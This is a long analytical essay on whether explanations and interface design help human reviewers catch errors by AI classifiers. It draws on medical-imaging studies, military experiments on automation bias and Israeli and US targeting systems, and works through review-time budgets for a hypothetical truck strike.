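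The difference is probably because a circuit board is easier to check. If the heat map highlights an empty space where the reference picture has a component, the worker can see that something is missing. When it highlights a faint shadow on a lung, the radiologist still has to decide whether the shadow is a lesion. A clear, close photograph of a truck beside a picture of a real launcher is more like the circuit board, but a truck that is distant or covered by a tarpaulin is more like the X-ray.

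### Written reasons

Kayser and colleagues compared heat maps with written reasons. Their 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays: 20 with the AI's diagnosis alone, 20 with a heat map, 20 with a written reason and 20 with both. The researchers selected the cases so that the AI was right 70 per cent of the time.

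Across all cases, no form of explanation made a significant difference to people's accuracy. When the AI was wrong, however, people were 6.2 percentage points less accurate with written reasons alone than with heat maps, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both. They nevertheless liked written reasons best and heat maps least. They also judged the AI with heat maps to be 17 per cent less accurate than the AI with written reasons, although both were equally accurate.

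Three radiologists had rated how much of the information in each explanation was medically correct. When a written reason contained mostly accurate observations but supported a wrong diagnosis, participants were 10.1 per cent more likely to accept the AI's mistake than when they had no explanation. The same could easily happen with the truck. "Long cylinders mounted behind the cab of a heavy truck" might accurately describe a delivery of drainpipes, and the reviewer could confirm every word without learning that the label was wrong.

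When right answers had good explanations and wrong answers had poor ones, people were 6.3 points more accurate with heat maps and written reasons combined than with no explanation. A reviewer can't use explanations only in such cases, because that would require already knowing whether the label was right. Developers can test how often a system gives convincing reasons for wrong labels, and leave the reasons out if it happens often.

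### Results from 2025 and 2026

More recent work has not shown that heat maps reliably help people catch an AI system's mistakes. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Of the 34 studies that explicitly measured decisions, 23 found that explanations had a positive effect. But only six studies explicitly tested whether explanations made clinicians less likely to accept wrong advice. Two found an improvement, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. The reviewers rated about 60 per cent of the 51 studies as having a high risk of bias.

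Several of the larger studies found little benefit from heat maps. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5 per cent accuracy unaided and 87.7 per cent with AI advice. Adding heat maps raised accuracy to 88.5 per cent, but the gain was not statistically significant. When people changed a decision because of an explanation, the change was for the worse 31 per cent of the time. In an experiment with 92 radiologists, heat maps did not reduce reliance on incorrect suggestions, even with numerical details added. Forty-five emergency doctors who used heat maps during real work did not change their diagnoses.

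Some of the positive results come from studies that could not separate the effect of the explanation from other influences. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists read 912 images without heat maps and then again with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7 to 99.9 per cent, but they had already seen every image once. A fair comparison would give some radiologists the heat maps first, or show the two versions to different radiologists.

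Showing people similar past examples may be more promising, though the evidence is thin. Ud Din and colleagues cite a study in which 16 clinicians saw similar cases before making a decision, and their accuracy rose from 78.8 to 80.9 per cent without signs of complacency. In another study, with only ten clinicians, arguments for and against a diagnosis improved their accuracy and their sense of when to trust the AI, much as the US Navy's evidence panel was meant to do. Ud Din and colleagues suggest that comparing alternatives makes people think more actively than looking at a highlighted area. In the largest experiment they describe, 118 people preferred counterfactual images to heat maps and understood them better, but they were not experts.

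Users' opinions are a poor guide to whether an explanation works. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) asked people who identify brief awakenings in sleep recordings how much they trusted their own scoring and the AI's. On average, they rated their trust at 8.4 for their own scoring, 7.3 for an AI without explanations and 8.8 for one with them. The researchers concluded that some of this trust was misplaced. Radiologists interviewed in *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* wanted heat maps, and one said a heat map boosted their confidence because they could see what the AI saw.

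*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) studied about 200 people who checked written factual claims with an AI's help. They reported using its explanations in 55.5 per cent of cases when the AI was right and 48.1 per cent when it was wrong, and some said that reading the explanations helped them find errors in its logic. People evidently used the explanations somewhat selectively, but the gap was small, and written claims are easier to look up than the identity of a truck.

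### When checking is cheaper than starting again

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) responds to these mixed results by arguing that an explanation improves decisions only if it helps people verify the answer. Its example is a maze. If an AI system answers only that there is a way out, a person has to solve the maze to check. If the system also draws the route, the person can catch mistakes by checking whether the route crosses a wall, which takes much less work than solving the maze.

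Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanation allowed this kind of check. In all five cases where it did, people and AI together did better than either could alone. In three of the other 24, the combination also did better, but it did so even when people saw only the AI's answers and confidence scores. In the remaining 21, it did not clearly do better. The pattern supports the argument, but Fok and Weld did the sorting themselves after the results were known, so it is weaker evidence than a successful prediction.

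*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) had tested the role of effort more directly. In the first experiment, 340 people chose between four possible exits from a maze, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 80 per cent of the time. Half saw only the AI's answer and half also saw its route. Seeing the route led people to accept fewer wrong answers in mazes of 50 by 50 squares, but made no difference in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25. In further experiments, routes helped more when they were easier to follow, and people accepted fewer wrong answers when they could earn more for accuracy.

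Explanations for military labels can rarely be checked as easily as the AI's routes through the mazes. Whenever the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall, so anyone who followed the line could see the mistake. A heat map doesn't expose every mistake this way. If the highlighted cylinders on the truck turn out to be drainpipes, the reviewer has found a fault in the classifier's reasoning, but if they look like launch tubes, they might still be part of a decoy.

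The factory experiment fits the argument, because a worker could quickly compare the highlighted spot with the reference picture. It also shows that an explanation's usefulness doesn't depend only on its type. Fok and Weld had concluded that people couldn't use the heat maps in earlier image experiments to verify an answer, but a heat map helped here, where workers had a picture to compare it with. Fok and Weld also say that verification is a matter of degree and depends on the person and the task.

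Heat maps may save a targeting reviewer less effort than they saved the factory workers, who had to search a whole circuit board for a small fault. A reviewer already has a box around the truck, so there is much less to search. If the truck is clearly visible, the reviewer may recognise the drainpipes without help. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes an earlier image experiment in which people often succeeded despite heat maps that highlighted the wrong areas, apparently because they could recognise the objects unaided. Heat maps will probably save the most effort when the important detail is small but unmistakable once pointed out, like the harpoon.

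Guo and colleagues dispute the claim that explanations have to allow verification. Information can improve a decision without revealing whether a particular answer is right. Suppose a display showed that the classifier had mislabelled four of the last ten trucks it saw at dusk. The reviewer could not use this to check the truck beside the house, but would have reason to rely more on their own judgement or wait for a better image.

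A more serious problem is that an explanation can raise trust in wrong labels as well as right ones. The survey *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* describes a 2021 experiment with more than 1,500 people, in which explanations made participants more likely to accept the AI's answers, even incorrect ones. In a smaller experiment described in *Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024), 41 people were 9.8 times more likely to trust a faulty AI system when it came with a misleading explanation. One possible reason, according to research cited in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), is that people take the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence without examining its content.

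Guo and colleagues' reanalysis of an older experiment on fake hotel reviews suggests this effect can be strong. Heat maps over the words raised people's accuracy by about 10 percentage points compared with showing the AI's answer alone. Highlighting words at random raised it by about 7, and the margins of error overlapped. Random highlights can't help anyone verify an answer, so the most likely explanation is that people were bad at spotting fake reviews and did better whenever something persuaded them to follow the AI.

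In targeting, that kind of improvement could be dangerous. Suppose a classifier proposes 100 strikes and ten of the labels are wrong. Without explanations, a reviewer accepts 80 per cent of the right labels and half of the wrong ones. With explanations, the reviewer accepts 90 per cent of the right labels and 60 per cent of the wrong ones. Correct decisions rise from 77 to 85, but wrong strikes approved also rise, from five to six. A developer who reported only overall accuracy would describe this as a success. With explanations, the radiologists also accepted more right labels and rejected fewer wrong ones.

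The evidence favours explanations that give the reviewer a specific question to check against the image. For the truck, the display could enlarge the area that most affected the label, at full resolution, and show it beside pictures of a real launcher and a truck carrying pipes. It could also name the second most likely label and mark the part of the image that supports that label. Short captions on these areas would be safer than a paragraph of argument. The extra reading need not take long, since Kayser and colleagues' participants spent an average of 43.1 seconds on each X-ray with both kinds of explanation and 36.0 seconds with none. In a three-minute review, those seven seconds matter less than having an image sharp enough to identify the cylinders.

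## What military personnel do with machine advice

Three experiments published in 2026 come closer to a target reviewer's job than the heat-map tests, in which doctors and factory workers were not deciding whether to kill anyone. *Black Box Warfare*, by Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, tested whether Israeli military personnel would approve strikes that an AI system proposed. Kahn and colleagues asked cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to identify aircraft with advice from an AI or a human analyst. Two members of Kahn's team had already run the same experiment in nine countries. For *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues had trainee officers in Australia decide whether to shoot people shown in video clips.

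| Experiment | Participants | What they saw | Time | Wrong advice | Track history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | A replica of a real targeting aid | Abstract gives no limit | Abstract mentions none | Abstract mentions none |
| Aircraft identification, nine countries and West Point | 9,000 adults; 236 cadets | A still picture of an aircraft, then advice | 7 or 10 seconds | About half | None |
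| Australian video clips | 81 trainee officers | A person approaching soldiers, with or without AI labels | About 20 seconds | Half of the labels | None beyond the clip |

These experiments therefore show how people respond to advice, but not whether they would use a replay or a change list to check it. In the Future Combat Air System demonstrator, an operator confirms or rejects a drone's labels. This is closer to the truck review, but the published accounts include no accuracy results.

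### Strikes proposed by an AI system

Shereshevsky, Shandler and Gross copied the interface and functions of a decision-support system that a military uses for targeting, then ran two experiments with the copy. Their abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), calls it a "high-fidelity replica". In the main comparison, participants assess target intelligence from either AI or human analysts, according to the University of Haifa's project outline, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*. The researchers wanted to know whether people would defer to AI because it seems objective, or prefer human analysts because of AI's limitations and doubts about who is accountable for its mistakes.

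Shereshevsky reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers rather than a machine, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. A reader's comment on Schneier's post describes this information as three points of source data for each proposed strike.

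The experiment could show that the extra detail improved scrutiny only if some proposals were mistaken and participants rejected those more often than the sound ones. Neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's summary mentions mistaken proposals or gives a rate of correct decisions. The abstract states that explanations promoted "more thoughtful evaluations" but doesn't define "thoughtful".

Suppose officers approve 70 per cent of an AI system's proposals and 80 per cent of similar proposals from human analysts, without noticing which ones are wrong. The researchers would find aversion to the algorithm, yet the officers would still approve about 70 per cent of the AI's mistaken strikes. If an explanation then removed the aversion, that figure would rise to about 80 per cent.

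The finding of no automation bias supports only a narrow conclusion. Comparing AI and human sources can show whether people favour the machine, but not whether they trust both too much. A lower approval rate for AI also doesn't necessarily show algorithm aversion, because the participants may have been suitably cautious about the AI and too trusting of the analysts.

According to the same comment on Schneier's post, men, political conservatives and people who felt vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. Militaries therefore have a reason to check whether different reviewers reach the same decision about the same evidence.

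The result is still useful to designers because it suggests that military personnel respond to evidence about where a recommendation came from. For the truck, the three points might be the visit to the depot, the shape of the load and the match with the earlier vehicle. But all three come from one drone's video, so a reviewer who becomes more willing to approve after reading them has gained no independent evidence.

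### Identifying aircraft in ten seconds

The West Point experiment did include wrong advice. In May 2025, cadets looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each was friendly or enemy. A guide showed them three features to check: wing taper, wing tip shape and tail shape. After five practice rounds with feedback, each cadet completed ten rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds.

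In most rounds, the cadet then received a message with an identification from an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The message described the adviser either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" for these conditions or as still going through it. The cadet could keep or change the original answer. In about one round in nine, the cadet received no advice and could not change the answer.

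The researchers randomized whether the advice was right. It was right in four of the experiment's conditions and wrong in four others, so about half of the advice was wrong, no matter who gave it or how well tested the adviser was supposed to be.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn first ran this experiment in 2022. Their 9,000 participants included representative samples of adults from the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan and South Korea, and city dwellers from China and Russia. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to avoid the algorithm's advice. Automation bias appeared among people with a little knowledge of AI and levelled off among the best informed. Horowitz and Kahn compared this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. Only 25 of the 9,000 participants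 answered the study's quiz questions about AI correctly, so few were well informed.

Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with the 702 participants from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets changed their answers less often, but the paper gives two sets of rates. In its tables of summary statistics, cadets changed their answers 14 per cent of the time and the public 23 per cent. In the figure comparing the experimental conditions, and in the text discussing it, the rates are 6.5 and 11.6 per cent. The paper doesn't explain why the two sets differ. The actual rates are therefore uncertain, but in both sets the cadets changed their answers about 40 per cent less often.

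Cadets also responded more than the public to what they were told about the adviser's testing. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when told the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when told testing was still under way. For the public, the figures were 11.7 and 11.4 per cent. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference to either group. Cadets changed their answers in 6.5 per cent of rounds with AI advice and 6.1 per cent with human advice, so they did not show the preference for human analysts that Shereshevsky and colleagues found in Israel.

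Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response to testing as a sign of well-calibrated trust. It usually makes sense to rely more on a system that has passed extensive tests, but in this experiment the "tested" adviser was wrong as often as the other one, so the cadets gained nothing by trusting it more. A reviewer could make the same mistake with the truck if the screen showed the classifier as fully tested but the tests had not included local trucks.

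### Four possible outcomes

To count errors, the researchers used only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could find the right answer by comparing the picture with the guide. They sorted these rounds into the four outcomes in the table below. The figures for automation bias and algorithm aversion are the researchers' own. The other two are estimates based on the assumption that exactly half of the advice was right.

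| Outcome | What happened | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | The advice was wrong and the participant switched to it | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Algorithm aversion | The advice was right and the participant did not switch to it | 45.1% | 44.4% |
| Correct use | The advice was right and the participant switched to it | About 5% | About 6% |
| Correct rejection | The advice was wrong and the participant did not switch to it | About 41% | About 46% |

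Kahn and colleagues conclude that people were much more likely to discount correct advice than to accept wrong advice. But much of what they count as aversion is probably agreement. They counted only participants who switched to the advice as following it, so a cadet who correctly called an aircraft an enemy and kept that answer after the AI agreed would count as averse to the algorithm.

The number of rounds supports this reading. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and AI advice came in about four rounds out of nine, which makes roughly 524 easier rounds with advice. The published percentages cover 516. The number would be much smaller if the researchers had kept only the rounds in which the AI contradicted the cadet's first answer. Correct rejection has the same flaw, because it would include a cadet who independently made the same mistake as the AI and kept the wrong answer.

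The researchers acknowledge part of this problem, noting that their measure can't distinguish distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer. They also note that the experiment tested only errors of commission, not errors of omission.

The figures for automation bias are more reliable, but they understate how often people followed wrong advice. The cadets' 3.9 per cent is 20 of 516 rounds, but automation bias was impossible in about half of those rounds because the advice was right. In a separate analysis of the rounds with wrong advice, the researchers' statistical model predicted that cadets would follow the advice 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent.

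Some of this difference may come from skill. In the practice rounds, cadets identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52 per cent, barely better than chance. People who are guessing have little reason to stick to an answer when an adviser disagrees, so part of the public's automation bias may have been a reasonable response to their own uncertainty.

Practice scores did not predict automation bias in the researchers' model, which counts against this explanation. But knowledge of AI didn't predict it either, which weakens the researchers' suggestion that the cadets' education and exposure to AI protected them. The cadets were also mostly men, while the public group had more women and came from nine countries. The public had taken part three years earlier, before AI chatbots came into wide use. Kahn and colleagues argue that this gap doesn't undermine the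 comparison because the task needs no technical knowledge, but people's experience of AI advice had changed a great deal by 2025.

People's stated trust in AI was a poor guide to how they used its advice. Cadets and the public reported similar average trust, 0.61 and 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the cadets were less than half as likely to follow wrong advice. This is a reason for caution about surveys such as the one in Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, which tested how nine features of military AI affected US service members' willingness to work with it. Such surveys can show which systems service members would accept, but not whether they would catch the systems' mistakes.

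In the harder rounds, which the researchers left out of their error counts, one of the three features was completely hidden, so participants could not check the advice against the picture. The truck's reviewer has a similar problem with the six-minute gap. A real reviewer could send the classification back for more information, but participants had to choose "friendly" or "enemy".

### Labels on a video

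The Australian researchers found no clear effect of AI labels in either direction. Their participants were trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Each played a gunner who controlled a weapon from 500 metres away and had to protect colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. In each clip, a person approached the colleagues and took out an object. The object was a rifle or a camera in one series and a gun or a phone in the other. The rules allowed the gunner to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

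Some clips had boxes and labels that imitated those of Athena AI, a commercial system that marks objects on a screen. A third of the clips had correct labels, a third had wrong labels and a third had none. Each participant saw 12 of the 24 clips and could shoot by clicking a mouse.

The first 54 participants watched clear video, and the labels made no significant difference to their decisions. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suspected that people had ignored the labels because they could easily see the objects for themselves. So the researchers darkened and blurred the clips and tested another 27 people, but the labels still made no significant difference.

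| | Right label | No label | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions, clear video | 78.6% | 78.2% | 75.9% |
| Correct decisions, blurred video | 69.4% | 66.7% | 72.2% |

These percentages probably cover all the clips, although the paper assigns them to the rifle-and-camera clips alone. They average 77.6 per cent for clear video and 69.4 per cent for blurred video, which exactly match the overall results for both series.

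The task was hard enough that labels could help a lot. The researchers' statistical model estimates that, in the clear video with a wrong label, participants made the right decision 94 per cent of the time when a person in military clothing took out a rifle, but only 32 per cent of the time when the object was a camera. This means that about two-thirds of participants would shoot a person holding a camera. In the blurred video, the figure for the camera fell to 20 per cent. The researchers think the camera's unusual shape made it hard to recognise.

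One passage in the paper gives the opposite impression, stating that participants watching the clear video were correct 96.1 per cent of the time when they should have held fire, but only 68.9 per cent of the time when they should have shot. The researchers infer that participants hesitated to pull the trigger, which is hard to reconcile with the shooting of so many people carrying cameras.

The caption to the same results describes them as sorted by what the participants decided, which suggests a better reading. Participants were right 96.1 per cent of the time when they held fire and 68.9 per cent of the time when they shot. An overall accuracy of 77.6 per cent then means that they fired in about 68 per cent of the clips, although only half showed an armed person. By this calculation, they shot about 94 per cent of the armed people and 42 per cent of the unarmed ones, so their main error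 was shooting too readily. These rates also fit the model's estimates for the camera and the phone.

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest why the labels had so little influence. The researchers had warned participants that labels could be wrong, and some may have ignored them completely. People also tend to prefer what they see for themselves to information from an unfamiliar tool. Participants may also have felt too sure of their own judgement to consult the labels. Most felt they had made the right decision even when they had not, and confidence was higher with the blurred video than with the clear one.

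The experiment leaves open whether labels have an effect. In the blurred rifle-and-camera clips, the model's estimate of correct answers for a person with a rifle and military clothing was 87 per cent with a wrong label and 70 per cent with no label. This difference was not statistically significant, but one that large would matter in combat, and 27 participants are too few to rule it out. The model also estimates a single effect of right labels for both kinds of object, so it doesn't show whether a right label on the camera helped in the clips where people made the most mistakes.

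### Too much trust or too little

The results conflict less than they appear to, because the participants had different ways of checking the advice. The cadets and the Australian trainees could look at the object themselves, though not always clearly. The Israeli participants were judging intelligence that another person or a machine had gathered. A reviewer of the truck would face both situations. At full resolution, they might recognise drainpipes and overrule the classifier. But they can't see what happened during the gap, so they may have to rely on the software's match between the two trucks. The same person could trust the system too little on one question and too much on the other.

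The stakes also differed. In *Black Box Warfare*, participants were especially wary of the AI when approving a strike could cause heavy collateral damage. In the Australian clips, holding fire could mean the death of a colleague, and participants shot many unarmed people. This may explain some of the difference, though no experiment compared the two situations directly. If it does, high stakes may make people cautious about AI only when caution means not attacking. A reviewer who believes that the truck is about to launch a missile at nearby troops might be less cautious.

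The stakes were not real. The cadets earned a small amount of course credit for taking part, and an Australian trainee who clicked on a person with a camera killed no one. Real reviewers may take more care, but they may also be tired, frightened or under pressure from a commander.

What people heard about the advice beforehand could also matter. The Australians received a general warning that labels might be wrong and seem to have disregarded all the labels. The US cadets received a description of how well tested each adviser was and followed the tested one more often. Neither message indicated when the advice was wrong. A more specific warning, such as "this classifier often confuses pipe carriers with launchers", might work better because the reviewer would know what to look for, but these experiments did not test one.

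Time limits of 7 to 20 seconds are much shorter than the three minutes in the truck example, and they leave little chance to examine evidence even if the screen shows it. Each participant also made only ten or twelve decisions, and about half of the advice was wrong. A force would be unlikely to use such an inaccurate classifier. Because automation bias tends to be worse with consistently accurate aids, the experiments may underestimate how often users of a good classifier would approve its occasional mistakes.

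### The dispute over Gaza

Much of the argument about trust concerns Israel's use of AI in Gaza, where the evidence comes mostly from news reports and official statements. One of Israel's systems, Lavender, searched databases for suspected combatants. *Black Box Warfare*, as quoted in a reader's comment on Schneier's post, states that Lavender identified more than 37,000 targets in the early weeks of the campaign. It also cites reports that many operators approved its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. At that speed, one person would need about 206 hours to review 37,000 targets, compared with 1,850 hours at three minutes each.

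Kahn and colleagues think the first reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. Citing later reporting by the Washington Post, they attribute the way Israel used Lavender to the confidence levels commanders were willing to accept. In *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) argues more broadly that AI generated targets at unprecedented speed and made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. The Israeli military says that trained people make the decisions, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI*.

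A trained officer may make every decision and still lack the time or evidence to recognise a wrong classification. The number of approvals doesn't show how carefully an officer reviews targets, because one who approves nearly all of them might be careless or might be working with an accurate system. An investigator would need to know how many targets were misclassified and how many of those the officers rejected.

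The experiments can't settle the question because they tested individuals, and some of the pressure to trust a system may come from the organisation. Kahn and colleagues note that standard procedures could instruct personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. If commanders allow reviewers to approve any "missile launcher" with a score above 0.90 and expect an answer within 20 seconds, a reviewer who approves the truck at 0.91 may be following the rules. Showing that reviewer the six-minute gap would help only if the rules allowed them to stop and ask for another drone pass.

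## Arranging the order and time of review

A reviewer who is allowed to request another drone pass still needs time to notice the gap. If a headquarters has six reviewers who each work ten hours a day, it has 3,600 minutes of review time a day. That allows 12 minutes per classification if the software sends 300 a day, but only 3.6 minutes if it sends 1,000. Replaying the truck's 40 minutes of footage at 20 times normal speed would take two of those 3.6 minutes, leaving 1.6 minutes to think about it and look at a second source.

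Actual review time would be shorter. If each reviewer spends 90 minutes a day on meals, briefings and handovers, 1,000 cases get about three minutes each. Cases also arrive unevenly. If 200 arrive in one hour, the reviewers must either give each only 1.8 minutes or let a backlog build up.

Giving all 1,000 cases 12 minutes each would take 20 reviewers. Dividing the time unequally would take fewer. Six reviewers could spend two minutes on each of 800 cases and ten minutes on each of the other 200, for a total of 3,600 minutes. But if the software picks the 200 with the lowest confidence scores, a truckload of drainpipes misclassified as a missile launcher with a score of 0.91 could get only two minutes. Facts from the record, such as a gap in the track, a close second match or an old database entry, would be a better basis for choosing.

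### Judging before seeing the label

A reviewer who reads "missile launcher, 0.91" before looking at the truck will probably look for launch tubes. The interface can prevent this by hiding the label at first. The reviewer watches the clips and records what the vehicle appears to be and whether the trucks before and after the gap look like the same one. The interface then shows the label. If it doesn't match what the reviewer recorded, the reviewer goes back to the images or passes the case on. An investigator can later see what the reviewer thought before seeing the label.

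In the aircraft-identification experiments at West Point and in nine countries, participants answered before they saw the advice, and they mostly kept their first answers. But no group saw the advice first, so the results can't show whether the order helped people reject wrong advice. In a single example of the opposite order, the crew of the Vincennes heard "F-14" before they judged the aircraft's behaviour.

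Judging first also produces many disagreements. Suppose a reviewer is right 77 per cent of the time, like the West Point cadets in practice, the classifier is right 95 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong:

P(disagree) = 0.77 × 0.05 + 0.23 × 0.95 = 0.0385 + 0.2185 ≈ 0.26

In 1,000 cases, the reviewer and the classifier would disagree about 257 times. The reviewer would be right in about 38 of these disagreements and the classifier in the other 219. Reviewers who always deferred to the classifier would let through the 38 classifier errors they had caught, but if they never deferred, they would be wrong in almost six times as many disagreements as they got right. Spending five extra minutes on every disagreement would use more than a third of the team's day. The method therefore helps only if reviewers have the time and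 evidence to settle disagreements.

Even with the label hidden, "launcher" is the obvious guess for the truck if every case in the queue is a proposed target. The headquarters could mix in vehicles that the classifier labelled civilian, which would make the first judgement more informative but add to the workload.

### Checks the reviewer cannot skip

An interface can block approval until the reviewer has opened the evidence or answered a question about it. Requiring a click is easy, but the heavy use of basic replay in the 2005 experiment showed that a click is a poor sign of careful review.

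A question works better if the answer varies from case to case and the reviewer can find it only in the evidence. A reviewer can easily answer yes to "Have you considered the track history?" without looking, but has to check the timeline to answer "How long was the truck out of sight?", and the software can compare that answer with the record. Three such questions at 15 seconds each would take about a fifth of a 3.6-minute review, or 12.5 hours of staff time across 1,000 cases.

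A correct answer shows only that the reviewer found the fact. Someone can type "six minutes" and still assume that it is the same truck. In the web-browsing study, people given a linked checklist still accepted wrong answers, although they did not have to follow the links. None of the three military experiments tested compulsory questions.

A hard stop relies less on the reviewer's attention because the software blocks approval whenever the record meets a set condition, such as a gap of more than a minute with no new classification afterwards, or a database entry that nobody has checked for a year. The truck's record meets both conditions. The reviewer must then get the missing evidence or ask a named senior officer for permission to continue without it. The conditions have to be narrow, because if half of all cases trigger a stop, senior officers will soon give permission without reading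 the reasons.

### Second reviewers and returned cases

Two people looking at the same screen tend to miss the same things, which limits how much a second reviewer helps. If one reviewer misses 40 per cent of wrong labels, two whose mistakes were unrelated would both miss only 16 per cent. Now suppose ten labels are wrong. Five are visibly wrong, such as a drainpipe labelled as a target, and each reviewer misses 10 per cent of these. The other five are wrong because of a fact that the screen doesn't show, so every reviewer misses them. On average, one reviewer will miss 5.5 of the ten and two will both miss 5.05, rather than the three or so expected if their mistakes were unrelated.

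Sending every case to two people also halves the time each can spend on it, to 1.8 minutes at the heavier workload. If either reviewer can block a case, and each rejects 5 per cent of the correct labels, together they could reject almost 10 per cent of them.

The second reviewer adds most when they have different evidence from the first, for example if one person studies the drone's video while the other checks the database entry for the depot. The second reviewer also should not know the first reviewer's answer. The captain of the Vincennes heard from two people that the aircraft was descending, but one was only repeating the other.

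Reviewers can also send a case back for more information, but this helps only if someone can supply it. If reviewers send back 100 of the day's 1,000 cases, and each needs ten minutes of fresh surveillance, drones must spend almost 17 more hours watching those sites. Many of those cases will wait while a commander asks for an answer.

The force must decide in advance what happens if the reviewer sends back the proposal to strike the truck and no new evidence arrives. Sending it back protects whoever is in the house if the proposal then lapses, but only delays the strike if it goes ahead by default after an hour.

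### A five-second minimum

A minimum delay is much less demanding for a force. *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, from the US advocacy group ARI, proposes that at least five seconds pass between a machine's lethal recommendation and the engagement it authorises. Its author, ARI policy analyst Jacqueline Viteznik, wants Congress to set this minimum by law. Services and commanders could require longer delays, for instance where many civilians are nearby.

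The lower limit on review time comes mainly from studies of drivers taking back control from automated cars. Drivers given less than about three seconds cannot gain even minimal awareness of the situation. Their understanding improves with more time, but more slowly after about seven seconds. These findings apply only loosely to targeting, because a reviewer sees the object on a screen, already labeled by software, rather than directly, as a driver sees the road.

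For an upper limit, ARI cites combat identification research in which position updates delayed by about ten seconds made identification significantly worse. That finding concerns old data more than waiting, since a ten-second pause doesn't make the positions ten seconds old if the display keeps updating while the reviewer thinks.

In five seconds, a reviewer can sometimes find a reason to stop but can rarely establish that a label is right. At 240 words a minute, a person can read about 20 words in that time, enough for the label, the score and a short warning, such as "out of sight for 6 minutes, depot entry 4 years old". The reviewer might also glance at one sharp picture and recognise drainpipes. They could not watch even one of the 20-second clips in the truck's change list, and a replay at 20 times normal speed would cover only 100 seconds of the truck's 40 minutes.

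The proposal would hardly slow the imaginary headquarters. Under a five-second rule, its six reviewers could approve 43,200 classifications a day. The five seconds would also have to start when the reviewer opens the case, or they could run out while the reviewer was finishing the previous one.

ARI acknowledges that the floor is not enough on its own. Its main example is the Tornado, a British jet that a US Patriot air-defence battery shot down during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Patriot operator had less than ten seconds between detection and impact. ARI argues only that every other safeguard needs some time to work, not that five seconds would have saved the crew.

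### When waiting costs lives

Delay can also cause deaths, so ARI exempts systems that defend against incoming munitions, such as Trophy and Iron Fist, which stop rocket-propelled grenades within milliseconds. It would also let commanders waive the rule when operations require it, and it accepts that an enemy whose weapons fire without this delay could gain an advantage.

Harder cases involve aircraft, boats and vehicles that might be about to attack. At Flight 655's speed of 380 knots, an aircraft ten nautical miles away would reach a ship in about 95 seconds. A five-second pause would use about 5 percent of that time, but a 3.6-minute review would still be under way when the aircraft arrived. If the Vincennes had faced an attacking fighter, a captain who insisted on a full review could have lost his crew.

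For a rough comparison, suppose the truck has a 70 per cent chance of being a launcher, as estimated earlier. Another drone pass would settle the question in ten minutes, and a real launcher has a 5 per cent chance of firing in that time. Waiting then carries a 3.5 per cent risk of a launch (0.7 × 0.05), compared with a 30 per cent risk of hitting the wrong truck by striking immediately.

If the missile would kill twice as many people as a mistaken strike, waiting is much the better choice, with an expected loss of 0.07 against 0.30 for striking. If it would kill ten times as many, the choice is close, at 0.35 for waiting and 0.30 for striking. If the crew has raised the launcher and will probably fire within minutes, the case for striking quickly is strong. One fixed review time would therefore not suit every case. The calculation leaves out the law of war, which requires attackers to do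 what is feasible to verify a target, and the bystanders who would die even if the label were right.

Starting the review earlier reduces the harm that waiting can cause. The system labeled the truck 25 minutes before a truck appeared beside the house. A reviewer who opened the case when the label was applied could have asked about the depot while the vehicle was still on the road. The only remaining check would have been whether the truck seen after the gap was the same one. Troops who might be in danger could also take cover while the reviewer waits for the drone.

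### Maven in the war with Iran

Public accounts of the Maven Smart System describe what it does much better than how people review its output. According to the Arms Control Association, senior US officials said the Pentagon relied on it to identify top-priority targets in Iran and help choose the weapons. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes personnel planning strikes by clicking, dragging and dropping, which reduces hours or days of work to minutes. Maven can suggest targets and help staff compare ways to hit them, including fuel and munitions.

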